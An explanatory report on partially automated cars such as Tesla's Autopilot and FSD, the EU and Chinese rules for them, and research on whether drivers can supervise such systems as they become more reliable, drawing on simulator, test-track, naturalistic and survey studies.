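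An EU exemption for one company could become the standard for all carmakers. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, once the EU authorises an exemption under Article 39, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the rules themselves, in this case by proposing changes to UN R171. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the next planned amendments to the regulation.

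### China restricted testing by customers

Chinese carmakers had also been recruiting owners to test unfinished driving software. In March 2025, a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance in the minutes before impact crashed, killing three people. The industry ministry then called carmakers to a meeting and told them to stop advertising Level 2 systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, stop testing software on customers, and get approval before sending out significant updates. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, intended to apply to new models from 2027.

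China has introduced Level 3 cautiously. In December 2025 the ministry gave permits to two models. A Changan saloon could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox car could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Fleet companies linked to the makers, rather than private buyers, were to operate them. These permits and the draft law, which would make the automaker liable while a Level 3 system is active, separate Level 2 from Level 3 more sharply than Tesla's approach does.

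### The case for gradual release

Tesla is the main advocate of releasing supervised automation early and improving it in use. In his 2016 plan for the company, Musk argued that partial automation, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability. On this view, each year of delay means more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, made a related argument. In most of its scenarios, releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Its model does not cover cars that depend on a supervisor.

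The second argument is that fatal crashes are so rare that a small test fleet cannot collect enough data to measure their rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system had exactly that rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). This falls to 5% at 275 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

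Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, or 275 million miles about every seven weeks. By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven less than 1% of that distance without a supervisor.

However, collision records from customers' driving reflect the performance of the car and the driver together. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the car has missed, no collision is recorded, even though the car made an error. Engineers can learn from the intervention, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it. In 2016 Musk expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved full self-driving. Tesla's cars still need a supervising driver, although their owners have passed 6.5 billion miles.

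Supporters also argue that people learn a system better in small steps. A driver who has used lane keeping for a year knows something about how it fails on worn markings before using automation on city streets. But updates can change the failures the driver has learned to expect, and a more reliable system fails less often, so the driver has fewer chances to learn how it fails.

The European Transport Safety Council disputes the early benefits. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no safety gain from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. If so, a country could get most of the benefit from automatic emergency braking, without asking anyone to supervise a car that steers itself through a city.

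### The case for going straight to driverless cars

Waymo holds the opposite position. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project, compared the gradual approach to hoping that practice at jumping would one day let a person fly. The engineering targets differ because a Level 2 car can be a good product even if it makes an error every few hundred miles, as long as the driver catches it, while a driverless car has to deal with every error itself, including by recognising when it should stop. Making a Level 2 car's errors rarer also makes the driver less ready for them.

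A company that goes straight to driverless operation also keeps supervision with people it can select, train, schedule and dismiss. These people can still be inattentive, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video. But a company can put two people in a car or shorten their shifts, which a carmaker cannot do with its customers.

The drawbacks are delay and limited reach. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public eight years after the commuter trial, and in late 2026 it still serves only parts of some cities. Drivers in rural areas have not benefited, while BlueCruise and Tesla owners have had years of easier motorway journeys. Driverless development also needs an investor willing to pay for a large fleet before it earns much, whereas Tesla's customers pay $99 a month to use the supervised version and provide Tesla with data.

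## Why does supervision get harder as the system improves?

The case for going straight to driverless cars rests partly on a claim about people: as a partially automated car makes fewer errors, its driver catches a smaller share of them. The reasoning runs as follows:

- Engineers improve the system, so its errors become rarer.
- People detect rare events less reliably than common ones.
- Drivers trust the system more after many uneventful trips, and watch it less closely.
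- Drivers who seldom steer or brake get out of practice and take longer to act.
- The driver is therefore more likely to miss the next error.

This conclusion is about the driver alone. The car and driver together may still become safer, because there are fewer errors to miss.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of the argument predates partially automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where automatic controllers do the routine work, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the controller and taking over when it fails. The irony is that operators can do these remaining tasks well only if they are already controlling the process.

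Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The driver of a Level 2 car has the same task when the system fails without warning.

Operators also lose skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

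A skilled operator can still be unready to act. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little information they already have. A driver approaching a stopped car at 70 mph has a few seconds to understand the situation and respond.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a lane-centring system could steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, and the driver would feel nothing until the system reached its limit. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Bainbridge also wrote that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

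The half-hour figure may not apply to driving, because a driver has more to look at than a plant operator watching a steady dial. The closest driving evidence is a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, summarised in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). Drivers pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving by hand, but their performance fell more steeply over the drive when they used automation.

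When a system's good record leads people to monitor it less closely, researchers call this "complacency". In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe a common form, in which people respond very poorly to the first failure after a period of perfect automation. They also cite a review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies from fields including aviation and process control. Overall, more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. Onnasch and colleagues compared amounts of automation, not failure rates, so their review only indirectly supports the argument that supervision gets harder as a system improves.

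It is less clear how far trust rises. In the model that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted to their 16 drivers, trust in each second equals a fraction *a* of its value one second earlier, plus a constant *c*, plus an adjustment for roadworks. On an easy road, trust settles at *c*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.08, it settles at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers allowed only models in which trust settles, and each person drove for well under an hour, so the study cannot show whether trust keeps growing over months.

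### Errors multiplied by misses

Suppose that the driver either corrects an error in time or misses it. Then:

Uncorrected errors per mile = system errors per mile × probability that the driver misses an error

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two factors interact:

| System makes one error every | Driver misses | One uncorrected error every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
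| 1,000 miles | 30% | 3,300 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% | 20,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 90% | 111,000 miles |

In the second row, the system makes a tenth as many errors as in the first, but the driver is thirty times as likely to miss each one, so three times as many errors are missed. In the third row, the system makes a hundredth as many errors as in the first, but the number missed is only halved.

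Improving the system reduces uncorrected errors whenever the error rate falls by a larger factor than the driver's probability of missing an error rises. This must eventually happen, because a driver can't miss more than 100% of errors. The first system in the table leaves one uncorrected error every 10,000 miles, so any system that makes errors less often than that leaves fewer uncorrected, even if its driver is asleep. The dangerous systems are the intermediate ones, whose errors are rare enough for the driver to stop watching but still too common to leave uncorrected.

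In the model, all errors are equally serious and equally easy to spot. In practice, engineers may fix the common and predictable errors first, which would leave drivers with the strange ones. The model also leaves out the mistakes people make when driving by hand, so it cannot be used to judge whether a supervised car is safer than an ordinary one.

To plot how supervision actually changes as a system improves, researchers would have to give similar drivers systems that differ only in how often they fail. Each experiment below instead measures how people respond to one pattern of failures.

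### When drivers expect an error

Drivers who know that an error is coming rarely miss it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds in a simulator. The car drove itself round a bend at about 18 mph, and a few seconds into each 15-second trial its steering went slightly or badly wrong without warning. Each person completed 192 trials, and the car left the road in only nine trials across the whole experiment, or 0.25%.

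The researchers measured the safety margin, meaning how many seconds remained before the car would have crossed the edge of the road when the driver took over. Drivers responded more slowly to gentle failures but still kept a larger margin:

Average margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × seconds available when the failure began

In half the trials, people also had to listen for target letters in a stream of speech. This cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller.

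Mole and colleagues then applied the pattern to British road designs. If a car travelling at 70 mph on a gentle motorway bend stops turning, it leaves its lane after 2.7 seconds. The formula gives an average margin of 0.33 + 0.36 × 2.7, or 1.3 seconds. They assumed that a driver needs at least half a second to steer back, so most drivers would stay in their lane.

That result assumes the driver expects the failure. Studies of takeover requests suggest that surprise adds about a second to the response, which would reduce the margin to 0.3 seconds, and the average driver would be too late. With that extra second, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures, both on the motorway bend and on a tighter rural one.

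This is a long extrapolation from a slow simulated car, and the extra second comes from failures that did trigger a warning. But it shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether drivers expect an error, and a more reliable system gives them less reason to expect one.

The same person's responses also varied from trial to trial, which accounted for about 61% of the predicted spread in margins, compared with 35% for differences between people. Choosing careful drivers, as Tesla did with its Safety Score, would therefore leave much of the variation in place.

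### Eyes on the hazard

Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, ran three experiments in which 106 Volvo employees supervised a modified XC90 on a test track while it followed another car at 70 km/h. After the automation had worked almost perfectly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

The test car was then about three seconds, or 58 metres, from the object. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed about 56 metres to stop. Drivers could also have steered round the object, since there was no other traffic. They had been able to glimpse it in a bend when they were 14 seconds away from it, about 11 seconds before the car in front swerved.

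In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise, and the car did not remind them to watch the road. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the hazard appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed. The instructions had said the car was self-driving and could handle the whole route, which may have encouraged the drivers to relax.

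The other 76 drivers received fuller instructions and reminders to watch the road, but the car did not brake for the object. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit it. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the path ahead throughout the last five seconds. Several said they had expected the car to brake or steer, and one had almost begun to steer before leaving it to the car.

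Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the automation to deal with it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining to themselves why they had not acted.

Looking away still mattered in the third experiment, where 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced off the path during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. The phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's title therefore better describes the crashes in which the driver had not glanced away.

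The 28% figure does not measure how often drivers would fail to act on a hazard on a real road. Two test leaders sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably would not have been dangerous. The experiment shows that people can watch a hazard and still fail to act after 30 minutes of reliable automation. How much the reliability contributed is unknown, because no comparison group drove by hand or used a less reliable system.

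### Seeing as early, acting later

Lee and colleagues compared manual driving with hands-off Level 2 automation. In a moving simulator at Leeds, 48 people drove both ways along a city street at 30 mph and met a possible hazard about once a minute. The researchers told them that the automation could not respond to hazards.

Drivers generally looked at the hazards equally early in both modes. They looked at one pedestrian, who stopped at the kerb, about half a second earlier with automation. But they braked or steered later with automation in all three situations that required action. The times below are measured from when the hazard developed, for example when a pedestrian began to cross.

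| Hazard | Driving by hand | With automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

People driving by hand often slowed as a precaution, including for pedestrians who never stepped out, while people supervising the automation tended to wait. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres for each second of delay. Misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation, since these supervisors knew the car would not brake for anyone. The instructions may explain part of the delay, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to slow down early.

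*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) also found that automation need not draw people's eyes from the road. The 34 participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated Level 3 car and only had to follow the drive and answer takeover requests. The share of time they spent looking outside did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving, nor did it fall significantly as automated driving went on.

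In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, drivers looked at a dashboard tablet about 1.6 times as much when the car was driving as when they drove themselves, and at the speedometer only a third as much. The tablet showed upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so looking at it was partly a way of monitoring the system. Cai and colleagues contrast their set-up with experiments in which people could do other things. In one of these, by Pipkorn and colleagues, the share of gaze on the road fell from 75% in manual driving to 41% in automated driving.

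Readiness also depends on where the driver's hands are and what action the failure calls for. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to reproduce a failure they had recorded in real Volkswagen and Tesla cars. In a tight bend, the system reaches its permitted limit on cornering force and the car runs wide into the oncoming lane. The warning appears only after the car has crossed the centre line. None of the 32 drivers kept the car in its lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds the researchers would expect of a surprised driver steering by hand. Part of the difference was the time drivers took to grip the wheel.

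In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason, and the correct response was to press the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to override the braking, although half of the group had received the information an owner's manual gives. The drivers seem never to have acquired this skill, rather than to have lost it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show ordinary steering skill fading, so the claim that it fades is the step in the argument with the least support from driving research.

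### Could experience or monitoring keep drivers ready?

Experienced owners may learn where a system fails and watch it more closely in those situations. Their trust would then not simply grow with use, and they would not have to look for rare errors everywhere. Paula and colleagues cite research in which drivers who knew a system's limits and had used it before braked about as quickly as people driving manually.

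Drivers also adjust their use of automation to the road. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch cruise control on and off in a simulator. The drivers used it less in complex traffic, but they had a practical reason to, because the brake pedal did not work while cruise control was on. They did not adjust to their own distraction, as doing mental arithmetic did not significantly change how much they used cruise control.

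Telling people about the limits helped much less in the Volvo study. Before the third experiment, the 60 drivers had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched a video on what to do about them. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still crashed, compared with five (31%) in a group of 16 who had read only a two-page manual.

Experiencing an earlier failure did not reliably protect drivers either. In the second experiment, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Drivers may learn to expect the kind of failure they have experienced, but not a different kind.

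Another objection is that a better system may need less help, so the outcome need not get worse even if drivers get worse at catching errors. The arithmetic above shows that this can be right. A better system might also fail more gently. In the Leeds steering experiment, each extra second before the car would leave the road added 0.36 seconds to the driver's margin. Gentle failures conflict with Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously, and drivers did take longer to respond to them. But for the drivers in that experiment, who were looking for failures, the extra time more than made up for the slower response.

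Good driver monitoring might keep drivers watching the road even as they come to trust a more reliable car, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In the Volvo study, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the path 93% of the time between 10 and 15 seconds before the hazard, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (2024) reports that studies for the German carmakers' association found no loss of visual attention in hands-off driving.

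Attention to the road does not guarantee action, however. In the third Volvo experiment, nine of the 30 drivers with reminders to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who only had reminders to look at the road, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

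Keeping drivers involved in the steering may work better than checking their eyes or hands. Hussain and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people reacted faster to silent failures in hands-on than in hands-off Level 2 driving. In the Delft experiment with the motorcyclist, George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing the wheel. Under shared control, the driver and the automation steered together continuously, and the driver could feel the automation's pull. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed against it, then gave way completely.

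Drivers reacted faster under shared control and had more time left before a potential collision. The researchers used slightly different signals to detect a reaction in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time.

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report feeling more in control of the car, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Drivers gave their ratings after each run, so the correlation does not show that confidence slowed them down, but it suggests that a driver who feels in control may not be ready to intervene.

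## How do drivers behave after weeks and months of use?

Most experiments on supervision last an hour or less, with a researcher close by. Owners use partial automation for months, usually unobserved, and learn how the system drives and how it monitors them. Road studies use in-car cameras to track this learning, while surveys and interviews record what drivers believe.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

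The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran two studies, each a month long, with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the first, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist is a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers compared how often people ate, groomed themselves or used electronics on highways with the system on and off.

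Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first drove before either update, the second after Volvo improved the steering, and the third after it also changed the attention reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did more of these distracting things with Pilot Assist than without it, whether they used the system a lot or very little.

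The first two groups were more distracted with the system on in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was highly distracted from the start and remained so, doing something else for more than 30% of the time it had Pilot Assist on. That group had the newest reminders, but the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, could not attribute the differences between groups to the software.

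Drivers chose when to switch the system on, which weakens the comparison with ordinary driving. Someone might wait for a quiet stretch of road to eat, for example, and also use Pilot Assist there. The rise during the month is harder to explain this way, but it may reflect drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car.

### Learning the rhythm of Autopilot's reminders

In the second study, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Each had half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor felt none for a while, the car began a sequence of warnings:

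1. A grey icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds.
2. A red icon and a short tone, for up to about 10 seconds.
3. More tones and then a continuous alarm, while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, which is roughly one every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers ended 98% of the warnings during the silent first stage, usually by nudging the wheel. In 126 cases, they nudged it with a knee or another body part.

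| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The videos show that drivers had learned the timing of the warnings, so the large drop in serious warnings in the first two rows isn't necessarily good news. The first stage has no consequences for up to 15 seconds, so a driver can let go, wait for the blue light, nudge the wheel and let go again. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off about a second sooner after a warning ended than in the first. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9.

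The change in where they looked is less clear. Glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the screen fell by 8, so the share of time spent looking at the road probably changed little. The reminders also drew people's eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56% during it.

In about half the cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the warning came but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to register, so a warning was not a reliable sign that the driver had let go. The cameras showed the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those nine, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the warnings began.

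One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the rest. Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them only two seconds after a lockout. Mueller and colleagues still regard lockouts as an effective deterrent, because the lockouts became rarer and the driver with 12 of them responded faster as the month went on.

The study examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one. A driver who read a phone while resting a heavy hand on the wheel might never have triggered a warning, and so would be missing from these figures. In about a third of the first-stage warnings, the cameras also did not show where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

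### Where drivers look

Drivers' attention can shift as soon as they turn on the automation. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined whether inattention builds up during automated driving, using data from 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the owners engaged Autopilot, glances downwards and at the centre screen rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. Vigilance research would predict a gradual decline in attention, so the immediate change looks more like a habit among owners who have already decided what they can leave to the car.

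In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer while Autopilot was on than after they took over. The researchers used these glances to build a statistical model that can generate realistic sequences of glances at and away from the road. Engineers could combine these sequences with simulated hazards, such as a stopped car coming into view of a driver travelling at 70 mph, to estimate how often drivers would be looking away when a hazard appeared.

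Drivers can choose a convenient time to switch the system off, but sometimes it switches itself off. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied such events among 14 drivers in *Drivers' response to automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*. The drivers' looks at the road became shorter, and their eyes moved repeatedly between the road and the instrument panel. Gershon and colleagues suggest that the drivers were trying to find out what had happened or which mode the car was in. This search takes drivers' eyes off the road just when they have to steer, so it matters how quickly they can read the mode indicator.

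### Evidence that drivers stay alert

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), was more reassuring. Fridman and colleagues recorded 21 Teslas over more than 300,000 miles of their owners' driving, about a third of it with Autopilot on. They reviewed nearly 19,000 instances of Autopilot being switched off and picked out those in which the driver was responding to a difficult situation, which occurred about once every nine miles. The drivers dealt with these situations in time, and Fridman and colleagues concluded that they had not come to trust Autopilot so much that they could no longer supervise it.

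The sample consisted of moments when a driver took over, so it left out hazards that drivers missed without consequence. The result also may not carry over to a system that goes hundreds of miles between errors, because drivers who have to step in every nine miles expect the next problem.

An IIHS experiment, *Bears in Our Midst*, tested whether drivers notice unexpected things on the road. About 30 people drove on a highway while a vehicle with a large pink teddy bear fixed to its back overtook them several times. The researchers later asked the drivers what they had seen. Those who already used partial automation and had it switched on during the drive were the most likely to remember the bear.

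Experienced users may therefore be able to use the attention they save on steering to look around. This is consistent with the studies of glances, since a driver can look down more often and still take in more when looking up. But noticing a bear requires no action, and the Volvo test-track crashes showed that drivers can see a hazard and still fail to avoid it.

### What owners say after months of use

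The longest experience comes from interviews. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, spoke to 103 Tesla drivers in early 2022. On average they had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta, the city-street system, for eight. Many of them described both benefits and lapses:

| Described with Autopilot | Drivers, of 103 |
|---|---|
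| Less mental or physical effort | 73 |
| Use on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 |
| Greater awareness of surroundings | 47 |
| Complacency, including eyes off the road | 46 |
| Hands-free driving, in some cases with a weight on the wheel | 21 |
| Loss of skill, or discomfort in an ordinary car | 19 |
| Mind-wandering or falling asleep | 15 |

These counts show how many drivers raised a subject and don't measure how common a behaviour is among owners. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, 91% of the drivers were men, and people may keep quiet about sleeping at the wheel. Still, one driver said, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up on Autopilot," and another admitted to nodding off with both hands resting on the wheel, so the car did not detect it.

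The same people described FSD Beta very differently. Twenty-five said it increased their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip, and others compared supervising it to babysitting. Thirty-one felt more ready to take over with FSD Beta than with Autopilot.

That contrast fits the argument that an unreliable system keeps its driver alert, and it comes from real owners rather than a simulator. But other differences could also explain it. FSD Beta drove on city streets, where there is more to watch, and Tesla had selected the testers and warned them by email not to become complacent. The versions on sale in 2026 make far fewer errors than those of early 2022, so if the argument is right, drivers should by now treat FSD more as they treated Autopilot.

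There are signs of this, but only in individual stories. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on the system about 95% of the time. His driving score in Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98%. The score reflects how smoothly the car drives, not how well he supervises it.

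Owners do learn some useful things about how the system fails. Drivers in the same interviews said they switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, when it behaved oddly, or when they thought the weather or the road did not suit it (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*). *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) quotes an owner who kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking. Most drivers in the simulator test by Paula and colleagues failed to override it.

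Experience can also lead drivers to trust the car when they shouldn't. Another owner told the interviewers that Autopilot often moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster some ten seconds later. The owner decided that this happened too often to be coincidence. A driver who has seen the car be right for reasons they couldn't see may hesitate to intervene the next time it does something odd, even when it is wrong.

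Experiments offer little support for the claim that manual driving skill fades. The 19 drivers who mentioned skill or discomfort mostly described unease, such as fear on a road trip in a friend's ordinary car, and nobody tested whether they drove any worse.

Surveys give a better idea of how common such attitudes are. In 2022, IIHS asked about 600 regular users whether they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Fifty-three per cent of General Motors' Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users. All three systems require constant supervision. Mueller and colleagues, using the same survey, report that drivers do forbidden things more often and for longer with the system on than when driving by hand, and believe that doing them is safer with it on.

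### Does sharing the steering change habits?

Some systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, stay on while the driver steers to adjust the car's position in the lane. This is called cooperative steering. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering when the driver turns the wheel. Autopilot then stays off until the driver reactivates it, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the car is back in the centre of the lane.

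IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) showed videos to 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems and asked what they would do with their hands in the situation shown. In one video, the owner's car approached a pickup and trailer whose left wheels were touching the lane line. In another, the trailer first weaved in and out of its lane.

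The two groups gave similar answers about driving on an empty road. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26% for the steady trailer and 29% for the weaving one.

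Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they then have to keep reactivating the system. This explanation is plausible and fits the Delft simulator experiment, in which drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering with the automation. Each group in the survey also contained one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so the difference is unlikely to come simply from whether the maker allows hands-free driving.

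But each group includes only two makes, and people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Cadillacs and Teslas in ways unrelated to steering. Owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side even on the empty road, where there was nothing to avoid. All the answers are also predictions that people made while watching a video at home. Most respondents believed their own system was cooperative whether or not it was, so if the design did shape their habits, they didn't notice.

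### Names and marketing

Owners form their first idea of a system from its name. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* cites Teoh's comparison of the names of several Level 2 systems, which found that "Autopilot" was the most likely to make people believe they could do other things while driving. In Teoh's survey of about 2,000 US drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving.

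Autopilot was also the most famous of the five, so some people may have been responding to news stories and online videos as well as to the name. Months of driving may matter more than the name. In the 2022 survey of regular users, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their car as self-driving, although "Super Cruise" suggests much less automation than "Autopilot" does. This may be because Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

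Tesla stopped using the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected that the system does not take over the full task of driving. American buyers still see the old name. Lambert found that, apart from the product name, Tesla's new German page is a translation of the American one. Tesla still promises there that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the page still ends with a section on the autonomous future.

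Researchers could use the renaming as a rough test by asking new owners in Europe and North America the same questions about what the car can do, although the two groups would also differ in their roads, laws and software versions. Similar answers would suggest that the name matters less than the advertising and the experience of watching the car drive.

Tesla also promotes the system from inside the car. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cites a WIRED report that a 2025 software update introduced the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi objects that Tesla is recommending a system that needs supervision just when the car has detected that the driver is less able to supervise it. Tesla could answer that a sleepy person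 will keep driving anyway and is safer with help. Several of the drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way about driving when tired, and one did so about driving after drinking.

### Tesla's own attention data

Tesla can observe far more driving than any university. Its European application includes 513 million lane changes, of which 2.5% followed a monitoring warning (2.2% on highways and 2.8% on other roads). Tesla uses this figure as part of its evidence that drivers are attentive.

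How much this reveals about attention depends on how well the monitor detects inattention. The warning rate combines three quantities:

Warning rate = (share inattentive × share of those detected) + (share attentive × rate of false warnings)

With invented figures, very different groups of drivers produce the same result:

| Drivers inattentive | Inattentive drivers detected | Attentive drivers warned by mistake | Warning rate |
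|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 2.5% |

Telling these cases apart requires comparing the warnings with an independent record of what drivers were doing. The month-long Autopilot study used video for this and found both kinds of error. About half the warnings went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel, while drivers who had learned the timing could keep their hands off for longer and still avoid the more serious warnings. Those error rates do not apply to Tesla's current system, which relies mainly on a cabin camera, but drivers can learn the camera's delay as they learned the wheel sensor's.

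Drivers may also be more attentive during lane changes than at other times, because the indicator and the car's sideways movement could prompt them to look up. A low warning rate during lane changes therefore does not show what drivers do during the long stretches in between.

Tesla also compared driver fatigue on North American highways in 2025. Its monitoring system recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and 1.34 in manual driving, about three times as many. The comparison covers 1.6 million miles with Full Self-Driving on, about 0.13% of the 1.2 billion highway miles that Tesla lists for it that year.

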